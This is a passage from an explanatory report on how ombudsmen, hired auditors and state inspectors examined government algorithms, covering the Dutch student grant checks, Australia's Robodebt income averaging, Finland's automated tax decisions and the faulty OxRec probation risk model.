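Dijkgraaf apologised on behalf of the government on 1 March 2024, when he sent parliament the reports. In November the government decided to reverse every fine and every reclaimed grant from the old checks between 2012 and June 2023. About 10,000 students were entitled to repayment. Erasmus Magazine's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025) splits the expected €61 million cost into €47 million for the students, about €4,700 each, and €14 million for carrying out the operation.

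The €61 million therefore mostly returns the students' own money and does not include damages. The ministry accepted liability for damages in April 2026, in another letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026). It plans to offer €2,000 plus interest to the 10,000 students whom DUO had penalised, and €500 to about 12,000 who had a home visit but no penalty. Penalised students can ask for an individual assessment instead. Up to 4,000 people whom officials visited during the pilots can also apply. The ministry expects this to cost another €80 million, about half of it for administration.

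Payment has been slow. In February 2025 the next education minister, Eppo Bruins, announced a first transfer of around €200,000, but according to the 2026 letter, the reversals and repayments began in September 2025. The letter gives no total of what has been paid so far. DUO expects to finish the repayments in 2028 and the damages in 2030, so many students were probably still waiting in 2026. DUO is handling the damages claims itself, although students had questioned whether it could be objective. The ministry has set aside €4 million for independent legal help.

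Some of the money will go to students who really did live with their parents. The ministry accepts this because DUO based all its decisions on unlawfully obtained evidence, even those against students who had broken the rules.

DUO replaced the profile with random checks. Giving every student an equal chance of selection removes the selection bias, but the checks find far less abuse. At the rates in the random samples, 1,000 checks would uncover about 37 improper grants, against almost 390 under the old process in 2014. In April 2026 DUO and the ministry were still developing a permanent system. Algorithm Audit had advised them to justify any new profile properly before using it. Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026) reports that a state commission on discrimination and racism went further in June 2026, recommending that the government stop data-driven profiling altogether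 and citing DUO as an example.

### How much depended on the journalists

The Dutch student grant checks show that hired auditors can be credible, since neither PwC nor Algorithm Audit protected its client. PwC's findings led to a government apology, and Algorithm Audit's second analysis reflected worse on DUO than PwC's had. Algorithm Audit also published enough of its numbers for an outsider to challenge its conclusions, including its generous use of the word "effective". The bias finding is credible largely because Statistics Netherlands, which had no stake in the grant checks, supplied the data on origin.

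Before either auditor started work, Dijkgraaf had already stopped the profile because of the news reports. He had also announced the investigation to parliament, so the ministry could hardly have hidden an unwelcome result. A hired auditor is in a much weaker position when the client has not publicly announced the investigation.

DUO's record before 2023 suggests that it might not have found the bias without the journalists. The agency had privacy audits, checks on misuse of the grant and yearly reports on effectiveness, but none of these covered bias. After the childcare benefits scandal, DUO asked whether the profile discriminated directly. It concluded that it did not, because the formula contained no field for ethnicity, and left the checks as they were.

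## Australia's Ombudsman and the Robodebt scheme

PwC and Algorithm Audit examined the Dutch grant checks because the bodies responsible for the checks hired them. An ombudsman doesn't need an invitation. A complaint from a member of the public is enough to start an investigation, and if many complaints point to the same fault, the ombudsman can open a wider inquiry, which Australians call an own-motion investigation. (Some newspapers give the same title to the person who handles readers' complaints, but that person has no legal powers.)

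The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who covers Australia's federal agencies, can ask for documents informally under section 8 of the Ombudsman Act or formally demand them. An official who refuses a formal demand without a reasonable excuse commits an offence. In 2017 the law had no penalty for ignoring an informal request. Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and key issues* quotes the passage in which a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, later pointed this out.

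The number of recommendations the agency accepted was a very misleading measure of the Ombudsman's Robodebt inquiry, though it is a natural one to use because the Ombudsman can only recommend changes.

### How averaging created false debts

Robodebt is the popular name for an automated system that Australia's Department of Human Services used to find and reclaim welfare overpayments. It involved no machine learning. The system compared the income people had reported to Centrelink, the department's welfare service, with what their employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records only gave totals for longer periods. Where fortnightly figures were missing, the system assumed that the person had earned the same amount throughout:

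assumed income per fortnight = income for the year ÷ 26

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian financial year, and then loses the job. From January to June they receive a benefit of A$600 a fortnight and truthfully report no income. Under a simplified benefit rule, the payment falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The person earned A$26,000 over the year, so the system assumes they earned A$1,000 every fortnight.

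| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income the system assumes | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None | A$600 |
| Benefit due on the assumed income | None | A$150 |
| False overpayment | None | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the debt comes to A$5,850 for a person who owes nothing. The system could automatically add a 10 percent recovery fee, bringing the bill to A$6,435.

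In this example, the error depends on the tax record covering the whole year. If the employer had recorded that the job ended in December, the system would have averaged the income over those six months and found no discrepancy. Casual workers could get a false debt even when the dates were right, because their income varied from one fortnight to the next. Averaging could also benefit a recipient.

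Richard Glenn, then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, described the case of a woman identified as Ms H in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). She left a job in November 2010, but the tax record showed her working there all year, and she received a debt notice for A$5,874.53. She sent bank statements and an employment contract, but Centrelink wanted payslips and a certificate from a business that had changed owners several times. The department eventually reduced her debt to zero.

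Before Robodebt, staff manually investigated about 20,000 of the riskiest discrepancies each year, out of roughly 300,000, and could use legal powers to get pay records from employers. Under Robodebt, the department expected to carry out about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17 and stopped asking employers for these records. Recipients had to show what they had earned, sometimes six years earlier, although the tax office required people with simple tax affairs to keep records for only two years.

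### What the Ombudsman examined in 2017

Complaints gave the Ombudsman's office an effective warning about Robodebt. The office told the Parliament of Australia that it received 331 complaints about the automated debts between November 2016 and March 2017. It opened an own-motion investigation on 10 January 2017, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023). Glenn's staff visited the department, attended briefings, read documents and studied the rules behind the system. They also had the details of individual complaints, so their access went somewhat beyond documents and interviews.

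Glenn found many faults in how the department treated people. Its letters left out the compliance helpline's phone number and asked recipients to "confirm" their income without explaining that the system might then spread the total evenly across the period. One casual security guard confirmed an annual figure that was correct and got a bill for A$3,777, which the department later cancelled.

Glenn reports that when the department recalculated five complainants' debts, the total fell from A$16,211 to A$1,210, a drop of 93 percent. People with badly wrong debts are more likely to complain, so these cases don't show how inaccurate the debts were overall. But they were a good reason to check a random sample.

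Glenn came close to doing this. His office asked whether the department had estimated how many debts were too high, and learned that it had not. He then suggested that the department test a sizeable sample, including the debts of people who had never replied. This was the right test, and the Ombudsman's office could have insisted on seeing the results before judging accuracy. Instead, Glenn said he was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS" (the department), a standard that the A$5,850 debt in the example would also meet.

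Glenn also defended the system against the charge that it had a 20 percent error rate. About that share of people who received a first letter turned out to have no debt once they explained the discrepancy. He reasonably objected that asking someone for an explanation is not an error, but the figure left out false debts among people who never saw the letter or could not find old payslips. The Dutch data protection authority faced a similar problem with parking fines, and at least made an assumption about drivers who paid without objecting.

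The report's eight recommendations covered matters such as the recovery fee, clearer letters, help with gathering evidence, support for vulnerable people, and an evaluation before any expansion. Glenn expressly declined to comment on the policy behind the system and left out his office's doubts about whether the law allowed averaging.

### The legal advice that went missing

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had known about the legal problem for more than two years. Its lawyers had advised in December 2014 that the law did not support using annual income to work out fortnightly entitlements. The emails in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people referred by the Royal Commission, make clear what happened to this advice.

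In January 2017, during the Ombudsman's investigation, a policy official asked one of the department's lawyers whether averaging was lawful as a "last resort". The lawyer said yes, but cautioned that the advice was general and did not consider where the income data came from. The Royal Commission later found that the advice was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it.

On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked for any legal advice the department had received on averaging, including past advice. The lawyer found the 2014 document and told colleagues it fell within the request. A policy official disagreed, but gave way after the lawyer's manager supported the lawyer. The official then drafted a reply that enclosed both pieces of advice. The draft that reached Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of the department, on 23 February contained only the favourable one. Wilson approved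 it, replying, "Thanks – fine to go."

The lawyer had also told her colleagues that the Ombudsman's request was informal, and that a formal demand would leave them very few grounds to withhold anything. The Ombudsman's office never made one.

The Ombudsman's staff noticed the gap because they already had a 2015 ministerial briefing, which mentioned that Social Services thought the plan would require a change in the law. The day after they received the incomplete reply, they asked for that earlier advice. The department then supplied both documents and said it had dropped its objection after the plan changed. The Royal Commission found that this was false. The department had withheld the instructions to its lawyers, which would have shown that the 2014 advice was about the same use of averaging.

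Meanwhile, officials at Human Services were trying to influence the wording of the report. The Ombudsman's office had sent them an outline on 30 January and invited comments. This is not unusual, and Algorithm Audit also worked DUO's comments into its report on the student grant checks. But one official told colleagues they had "a great opportunity to effectively co-write the report", because investigators short of time could copy and paste the department's suggestions. Another warned that words such as "improve" and "clarify" would suggest something was wrong with the system.

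These emails show what the officials wanted but not how much of it they got. But the final report was milder than an earlier draft on the most important point, the scheme's legality. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports that the Ombudsman's office removed questions the draft had raised about it. Glenn thanked the department for its cooperation.

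Human Services had also hired PwC in 2017 to help with the system's operational problems. The Royal Commission concluded that in about June, after Glenn had reported, the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, told PwC not to deliver its nearly finished written report. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found no corrupt conduct by Campbell, and none of the eight documents that PwC gave it recorded such an instruction. On either account, the department paid PwC's full fee for the review but ended up with no final report that an ombudsman could have asked for.

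### How far the Ombudsman was to blame

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It made a similar finding against Mark Withnell, a Human Services official who had misled colleagues at Social Services in 2015, and cleared the other four people. It did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors because important admissions they made to it are not admissible in a criminal trial.

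Even this investigation had trouble with its independence. In April 2024, the commission decided not to act on the referrals. It reconsidered only after its inspector found that the commission's head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six.

The deception does not fully excuse the Ombudsman's office. When Glenn published his report in April 2017, his staff already had the 2014 advice, and critics had publicly suggested that averaging might be unlawful. According to InDaily, Glenn told the Royal Commission that he had doubted the department's legal advice at the time and that he should have referred the matter to a tribunal.

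The Royal Commission was harsher. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* reports the commission's finding that Glenn failed to "confront a fundamental issue" by neither obtaining nor recommending outside legal advice. The commission also found that his report gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy" because it withheld comment and was unclear.

That judgement seems fair. The departments could hide their own legal advice, but the Social Security Act was public. An independent lawyer could have given an opinion using the Act and a description of the averaging rule, without help from either department. Glenn's staff identified the right question but relied on the lawyers of the departments they were auditing to answer it.

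### What ended the scheme, and what it cost

Human Services paused the system in January 2017 to make improvements and resumed it after the Ombudsman's report. The department accepted all eight of the report's recommendations, and in April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) announced that it had made "significant progress" on them. Judged by the recommendations alone, the 2017 investigation had succeeded. But although the department's letters had improved, it was still billing people for money they did not owe.

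Lawyers and a court ended the scheme. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. In November the government changed its approach, and on 27 November the Federal Court made its orders in the Amato case, according to the Ombudsman's 2021 report, quoted in barnoldlaw (2021). The government later announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone, cancel existing debts based on it, and repay what it had collected. The scheme ended in 2020, after nearly five years, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

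The government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’* (2023). The Prime Minister's figure of more than 500,000 victims is probably higher because it includes people who received a debt notice but did not pay. After the latest class action settlement won approval in June 2026, the total cost to the government exceeded A$2.4 billion, SBS News reports in *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Refunds can account for only about a third of this, and the rest includes compensation and, presumably, debts the government wrote off.

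Some people are still waiting for money. In September 2026 parliament passed a bill to protect the latest payments (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026).

About 125,000 people are due compensation, which the law exempts from tax and income tests, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Without the exemption, compensation for false debts could have counted as income and reduced the victims' benefits.

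### Stronger powers for the Ombudsman

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, five of them about the Ombudsman. It recommended that officials have a legal duty to assist investigations and that the Ombudsman keep a log of communications with any agency under an own-motion investigation. A log would make it easier to see whether an agency had helped write the Ombudsman's report about it.

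Parliament turned two of the five into law. Since 15 February 2025, agency heads and their staff have had to use their "best endeavours" to assist the Ombudsman, who also has wider powers to obtain information. Fellows notes in *Bills Digest No. 22, 2024-25* that the bill went further in some respects than the Royal Commission had asked. For example, investigators can get remote access to an agency's records through a user account or laptop that the agency provides, according to iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill*.

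Remote access may prove more useful than the duty to assist, because an investigator who can search an agency's records does not have to wait for an official to decide which documents fall within a request. The duty to assist is vaguer, and the officials who left out the 2014 advice already knew that their own lawyers thought the Ombudsman had asked for it.

The law makes it harder for officials to conceal documents, but it cannot make an ombudsman act on them. Dreyfus, the then Attorney-General, was therefore too hopeful when he presented it in *Action to stop Robodebt happening again* as a way to ensure that nothing like Robodebt could recur.

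### The cancelled job-seeker payments

Iain Anderson, the current Ombudsman, has been more willing to address questions of law. People who receive income support while looking for work must complete tasks such as job applications and interviews. Until 2022, officials had to cut or cancel payments if someone persistently failed to do so. Parliament then changed the law so that an official first had to consider the person's circumstances, but nobody updated the computer system, which kept cancelling payments automatically by a fixed rule.

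Between April 2022 and July 2024, 964 people lost their payments this way, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*. The problem affected another 45 people after the responsible department had paused such cancellations. According to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*, the cancellations happened because officials had intended the new law not to require changes to existing systems, and wrongly assumed that the people drafting it knew how the software worked.

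Anderson opened an investigation in February 2025 and published his first report that August. He found that the cancellations were unlawful and that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had not set up a framework of digital protections, more than three years after parliament had required one. The department accepted all his recommendations the day the report came out, in its *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025). Anderson published a second report in December, and the department accepted the recommendations that applied to it.

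The department had paused the cancellations in July 2024 and reported the problem to the Ombudsman that December, so it is hard to credit him with stopping them. Because the department came forward, the case provides little evidence of whether his new powers would work against officials who wanted to hide something. His contribution was to establish publicly that the system had broken the law. The department had accepted his recommendations, but Robodebt is a good reason to wait for evidence that it carried them out.

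### Finland's automated tax decisions

On 20 November 2019, a week before the Australian court's orders, Finland's deputy parliamentary ombudsman, Maija Sakslin, issued a decision on automated tax decisions. She found it regrettable that the Tax Administration had adopted automation widely without a proper legal study, and called for the government to examine without delay what rules public agencies in general needed. She later summarised the decision in a statement on a draft law, Eduskunnan oikeusasiamiehen kanslia's *Lausuntopyyntö luonnoksesta hallituksen esitykseksi eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (2022).

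Legislation followed slowly. The draft general law that Sakslin commented on came two and a half years after her decision, and a separate draft for tax and customs followed that summer. She deserves only part of the credit, because Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee had also been pressing for general rules. The Tax Administration can now lawfully decide tax matters partly or wholly by automation, as YTJ's *Automated decision-making* explains to taxpayers.

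The most important difference between the Finnish and Australian cases was probably the question each ombudsman chose to answer. Sakslin asked whether the automation had a proper basis in law, which she could largely work out from the law itself. Glenn mainly examined how well the department ran its system. The Finnish office also has a clearer role in lawmaking, because the constitution requires its annual report to parliament to cover shortcomings in legislation, according to the Parliamentary Ombudsman of Finland's *Summary of the Annual Report 2019*. But Glenn could have sought outside legal advice or tried to bring the matter before a tribunal.

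The agencies also had different interests. Finland's tax authority could keep automating once parliament supplied a legal basis, so it had little to lose by answering honestly. Australia's departments had promised savings of about A$1 billion from averaging, and much of that money depended on people paying debts they might not owe. A new law could have made those debts legal without correcting the errors in them.

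The Royal Commission recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. It also proposed a body with the power to audit the technical side and the fairness of automated decisions. Such audits would be closer to the Dutch state auditors' examination of the probation algorithm than to an ombudsman's work.

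## Dutch state auditors and the OxRec probation algorithm

State auditors can look inside an algorithm without waiting for a complaint or an invitation from the agency that uses it. In the Netherlands, the Court of Audit has examined algorithms across central government. The Justice and Security Inspectorate has examined in great detail OxRec, a statistical model that the probation service used to estimate how likely a suspect or offender was to commit another crime. The inspectors compared the model's code with the formula its developers had published and found that the service had never run it correctly.

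### The Court of Audit's wider checks

The Dutch constitution provides for the Court of Audit. The Court chooses what to audit, has a legal right to see ministries' records and publishes what it finds, but it cannot order a minister to change anything. In 2021 it published a framework for auditing algorithms, so agencies can read the criteria before an audit. The framework covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT security and ethics.

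In 2022 the Court applied the framework to nine algorithms in daily use, and only three met all the basic requirements. The police, for example, had not checked for bias in the system they used to forecast where and when crime was likely. The office responsible for identity documents used a supplier's software to check passport photographs and could not verify the results for itself. Nine algorithms are too few to give a failure rate for the whole government.

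The Court surveyed AI use across central government in 2024. Seventy bodies reported 433 AI systems, only 5 percent of which were in the national algorithm register. The Court noticed that agencies had an incentive to rate their systems as low-risk, because a higher rating brings more obligations. Canadian departments have the same incentive when they fill in their questionnaire. A survey can't remove that incentive, since the auditors learn only about the systems that agencies choose to report.

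A more recent case shows how little may happen after a critical finding. Since 2022, the Dutch benefits agency has used an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them a personal adviser before the debt grows. By June 2024, more than 1,800 parents had accepted, most of them found through the algorithm. In May 2025, the Court reported serious faults. One worry was that colleagues who investigate abuse could read the advisers' notes on conversations with parents. In December 2026, the agency was still using the algorithm and had not registered it, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), a news agency story based on reporting by de Volkskrant.

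The agency may have seen less urgency because this algorithm is meant to help people. But parents who remember the childcare benefits scandal have good reason to ask who can read what they tell an adviser.

### How OxRec works

The three Dutch probation organisations advise prosecutors, judges and the prison service about suspects and offenders. A probation worker first reviews nine areas of the person's life, such as housing, money and addiction, and then fills in OxRec. Workers did this about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, according to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, an early 2026 report by the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid.

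OxRec has 13 inputs: sex, age, length of detention, a violent current offence, an earlier violent offence, marital status, education, employment, income, a neighbourhood score, alcohol misuse, drug misuse and mental health problems. Researchers at the University of Oxford developed it in 2016 from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. They used a Cox model, a common statistical method for estimating how soon an event will happen.

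Each answer adds something to a person's score or takes something away. For violent reoffending, drug misuse adds 0.4117 and being a woman subtracts 1.364. A formula then turns the total into a probability. In the standard form of a Cox model, it is:

risk within two years = 1 − S^exp(score)

Here S is the share of people with a score of zero who do not reoffend within two years, and exp is the exponential function. Because of the exponential, each addition to the score multiplies the rate at which people reoffend. Drug misuse multiplies the rate of violent reoffending by exp(0.4117), or about 1.5. A woman's rate is about a quarter that of an otherwise identical man.

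Finally, the software puts the person in a risk category, with different limits for reoffending in general and for violent crime.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reoffending | Below 30% | 30% to 50% | Above 50% |
| Violent reoffending | Below 10% | 10% to 30% | Above 30% |

### Three faults in the code

The developers had published the formula and all the parameters, so the inspectors could check the software against an exact standard. They studied the source code, functional design and version history, and found three faults, all dating from 2018.

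The most serious error was that the software had swapped OxRec's formula for people who have been in detention with its formula for people who have not. As a result, it overestimated the risk for people who had not been detained and underestimated it for those who had.

The software also treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. By luck, this did no further harm, because the swap then gave these people the correct formula.

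| Person | Right formula | Formula the software used | Formula if only the swap is repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not detained | Non-detained | Detained | Non-detained |
| Detained for less than six months | Detained | Detained | Non-detained |
| Detained for six months or more | Detained | Non-detained | Detained |

The last column shows that if a programmer corrected the swap but left the six-month rule alone, people with short detentions would start getting the wrong formula, and their risk would look too low. The probation service repaired the swap in autumn 2025, according to Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the government's response to the report. The response mentions "some" adjustments but does not specify whether the six-month rule was among them.

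The third fault was in the calculation for general reoffending, where drug misuse should have added 0.571 to the score but the software added only 0.512.

Nobody outside the probation service could have seen any of this in the published formula. The inspectors called the service transparent about its algorithms, and anyone could look up how OxRec was supposed to work, but the service was running something different. A sceptical lawyer might have caught the discrepancy by calculating a client's risk by hand and comparing it with the percentage in the probation report. A programmer could have caught it more easily by running a few test cases with known answers, but the inspectors found the service's software tests inadequate.

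### What the drug error does to one person's risk

The difference between 0.571 and 0.512 is 0.059, and exp(0.059) is about 1.06, so the software underestimated the rate of reoffending by about 6 percent for someone who misuses drugs.

Suppose the software gives such a person a 29 percent risk of reoffending within two years, and everything else in the calculation is right. The chance of not reoffending is 0.71. To correct it, one raises it to the power of 1.06:

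corrected risk = 1 − 0.71^1.06 ≈ 30.5%

The person moves from low to medium risk. The same correction for other people who misuse drugs gives these results:

| Risk according to the software | Corrected risk | Change of category |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21.1% | None |
| 29% | 30.5% | Low to medium |
| 40% | 41.8% | None |
| 49% | 51.0% | Medium to high |

These figures leave out an adjustment in the Dutch version that lowers everyone's risk. Including it would probably make the differences slightly smaller. The drug error can't change anyone's risk by much more than two percentage points, so it matters only to people close to a limit. On its own, it is far too small to explain the errors the inspectors found in their simulation.

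### Where the 21 percent comes from

To measure the combined effect of the faults, the inspectors created a set of more than 2.9 million imaginary people, one for every possible combination of answers. They calculated each person's risk twice, first with the correct formulas and parameters and then as the probation service's software did it. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid reports how often the two calculations led to different risk categories:

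| | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Software's category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Software's category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The errors changed the risk category in about 21 percent of cases for general reoffending and about 6 percent for violent reoffending. For general reoffending, the software set the risk too low in 75 percent of cases, by an average of 4.9 percentage points. When it set the risk too high, the average error was 6.2 points. Some errors in both directions exceeded 15 points. For violent reoffending, the average errors were 1 point or less because the formulas for detained and non-detained people are more alike for that prediction.

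Nobody has calculated what share of the 43,500 assessments a year put people in the wrong category. It could be higher or lower than 21 percent, because the simulation counts each combination once, however rare it is in real life. A complete list of combinations contains as many women as men, and as many people with a negative income as with a middling one. The people whom probation workers assess are very different, so the 21 percent can't be used to conclude that about 9,000 people are put in the wrong category every year.

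The original Oxford model has 15 inputs, and the Dutch version leaves out two of them, migration background and severe mental disorders such as psychosis. The inspectors counted the effect of leaving them out as part of the error, so the ministry was imprecise when it attributed the 21 percent to faults in the software.

It makes sense to count the omission of severe mental disorders as an error. The developers had no Dutch data on these disorders, so the software treats everyone as if they had no such disorder, and a person with a psychosis gets a risk that is too low by the model's own standards. But the simulation probably gives this problem too much weight, since half of the combinations in a complete list would include such a disorder. This may be one reason the software's estimates were so often too low.

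The probation service deliberately removed migration background from OxRec, because treating people differently by ethnicity would violate the constitution. Everyone instead gets 30.75 percent of the points for a migration background, which was the share of the Swedish prisoners who had one. Some of the difference from the benchmark that the inspectors measured therefore comes from a decision that most people would consider right, and it would remain even if every error in OxRec were fixed.

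News reports also tended to confuse the formula's estimates with the actual risk. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that the risk of reoffending had mostly been "estimated to be lower than it was". The inspectors showed that the estimates were lower than the published formula would have given. They did not check how many people reoffended, so they could not show that the published formula would have predicted better. It probably would have, but there were serious doubts about that formula too.

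### Swedish prisoners and Dutch suspects

Everyone in the developers' data had been in a Swedish prison between 2001 and 2009. Dutch probation workers used OxRec on prisoners, but also on convicted people who had never been in prison and on suspects with no convictions.

Before the service started using OxRec, it asked the developers to test the model on the records of 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. One of the two things they measured was discrimination in the statistical sense, or how well the model separates people who reoffend from those who don't. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. OxRec scored 0.75 in Sweden but only 0.68 in the Netherlands, which the inspectors classed as "limited".

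The other was calibration, which means that if a model gives 100 people a risk of 20 percent, about 20 of them should reoffend. OxRec greatly overestimated the risk for Dutch people, so the developers lowered everyone's result by the same factor. This corrected the average, but it could not make the model better at distinguishing people who would reoffend from those who would not, because the weights for age, drugs and all the other factors still came from Sweden.

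Eleven of the 13 inputs also had different definitions in the two countries. In Sweden, a person counted as employed if they did at least four hours of paid work a month. Dutch probation workers also counted voluntary work and caring for children. The Swedish data contain no evidence for giving caring for children the same weight as paid work, though someone who stays at home with a toddler might be a lower risk than someone with nothing to do.

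The service could have dealt with most of these problems by recalculating all the weights from Dutch data. It had been collecting suitable data since 2018 but never used them for this.

The inspectors also examined three other risk tools, the Static-99R, Stable-2007 and Acute-2007, which probation workers use for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. Workers score each answer and add up the points. The inspectors found no faults in the software for the individual tools, but it didn't combine their results as the manuals require. Only the Static-99R had been tested in the Netherlands, on data from 1995 to 2002. Workers see only the word "high", not the percentage behind it, although "high" starts at a 19.6 percent risk on the Static-99R and at 50 percent for general reoffending in OxRec.

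### How much the number mattered

The probation service says that OxRec only supports its staff, who compare their own judgement with its result. The staff's final judgement matched OxRec's category in 78 percent of cases in 2023 and 2024. It is hard to infer OxRec's influence from that figure, because two competent assessments of the same person should agree most of the time.

Other evidence suggests that OxRec influenced workers' judgements as well as reflecting them. The software showed its result and then immediately asked for the worker's final judgement, which is likely to make people anchor on the number. A worker who disagreed had to give reasons. In a training podcast, the service told staff that their own judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin. The podcast also suggested that when OxRec rated a risk as low and the worker thought it was medium, the worker should check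 whether the percentage was one or two points (about the size of the drug error) away from the next category, and adjust the judgement accordingly.

The inspectors interviewed five probation workers, who gave mixed accounts. Some said that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment and could settle a doubtful case. Others said they still had to justify their conclusion in full and could depart from OxRec. Five people can't represent the whole service, but researchers at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam had reached a similar conclusion in 2021 from a larger statistical analysis. They found that OxRec and a person's criminal record had the most influence on the final judgement, and that OxRec had the most influence for violent crime, but they concluded that it was not decisive.

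Cynthia Liem, a professor at Delft University, told the television programme Nieuwsuur that algorithms "make it very attractive not to think", according to DutchNews.nl. Probation workers could hardly have thought critically about OxRec even if they wanted to, because the software didn't show them which answers had raised a person's estimated risk.

### The professor's warning and the missing paperwork

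In a 2020 article, the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued that OxRec's neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because people with a migration background are more likely to live in certain areas. The probation service replied that OxRec did not ask about ethnicity. The minister told parliament that the score selected people by socio-economic status, not by ethnicity. DUO gave much the same defence of its student grant checks three years later. Both defences fail because criteria that leave out ethnicity can still disproportionately select people with a migration background.

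The probation service did nothing to prevent, measure or reduce possible discrimination in the following five years. It also argued that the neighbourhood score had a minimal effect, of 0 to 2 percentage points on average. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers neighbourhood and income probable proxies for race or nationality. An agency may use them only if it shows that they substantially improve the predictions, that no reasonable alternative exists, and that the benefits outweigh the harm. A score that barely changes the result can't easily meet the first condition, so the service's argument undermined the case for keeping it.

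On this basis the inspectors called the two inputs prohibited. Their conclusion is a legal one, that the service had not done what was needed to justify using them. They didn't test whether OxRec gave worse results to people with a migration background. Algorithm Audit had run that kind of test on DUO's profile, with help from the national statistics office.

In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (2026), a member of parliament put a reasonable counterargument to the government. Income and neighbourhood correlate with reoffending, so a model that ignores them may be less accurate. The state secretary for justice agreed that this risk exists and promised to remove the inputs only if they led to unjustified distinctions. The service could largely settle the matter by recalculating the weights without the two inputs and checking how much accuracy the model lost, but by early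 2026 it had not done so.

The service had also not done the legally required assessment of this kind of profiling. Its data protection impact assessment covered its advisory work as a whole and did not mention algorithms. A proper assessment could have forced the service to answer van Dijck, but it probably would not have uncovered the swapped formulas, which only someone who read or tested the code could find.

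OxRec was also missing from the national algorithm register during the inspection. The register's later entry, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, last changed on 15 December 2025, lists the start date as April 2018 and the status as "in use". The field for impact assessments is empty.

The service thought OxRec was not AI, because the model does not keep learning while in use. The inspectors considered it a high-risk AI system under the EU's AI Act, because a computer had derived its weights from data. By the same reasoning, the three tools for sexual offences are not AI, because people devised their points. The classification affects which duties apply to OxRec from 2030, but the swapped formulas would have been just as harmful if OxRec were not AI.

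The inspectors cite Van Dijck's article as one of the reasons they chose the probation service for their first investigation of algorithms, and they interviewed him for the investigation.

### From the July warning to the pause

The inspectors worked from January to October 2025. In July, before the final report, they told the boards of the three probation organisations what they had found and warned them about the risks of using OxRec. The ministry also heard about the preliminary findings around the middle of the year.

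The service commissioned a data protection impact assessment, started a programme to improve how it managed algorithms and, in the autumn, corrected the swapped formulas, but it kept using OxRec. The inspectors delivered their final report in December. The ministry published it on 12 February 2026, and the service paused OxRec the same day. At the usual rate, its staff would have made about 25,000 more assessments between the warning and the pause, although those made after the autumn correction should have been more accurate.

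A member of parliament asked why it had taken so long to pause OxRec. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (2026), the state secretary answered that a pause affected many employees' daily work, and that the service needed time to agree on new procedures so that the quality of its advice would not suffer. This answer is not very convincing, because the replacement seems simple. Probation workers now make the same structured assessment as before, without OxRec at the end, and have a colleague check it. It is hard to see why that took seven months to arrange when the alternative was to keep using a tool with known faults.

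The inspectors could have pushed harder. They wrote that it would be "logical" to repair the faults as soon as possible, and to suspend OxRec if quick repairs were impossible, but they left this advice out of their five formal recommendations. They had not studied how a suspension would affect the service's work, and the service had told them the consequences would be very serious. It is unclear whether they softened their advice for this reason. The service nevertheless managed to suspend OxRec soon afterwards.

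The Inspectorate is also less independent than the Court of Audit. It belongs to the Ministry of Justice and Security, which is politically responsible for the probation service and which the service had asked to fund the improvements. But the probation service didn't choose or pay the inspectors, and they had published their criteria before they began. The severity of the report suggests that belonging to the ministry didn't stop them from criticising the service. They could examine anything in the code, whereas DUO had kept several legal and political questions out of Algorithm Audit's assignment.

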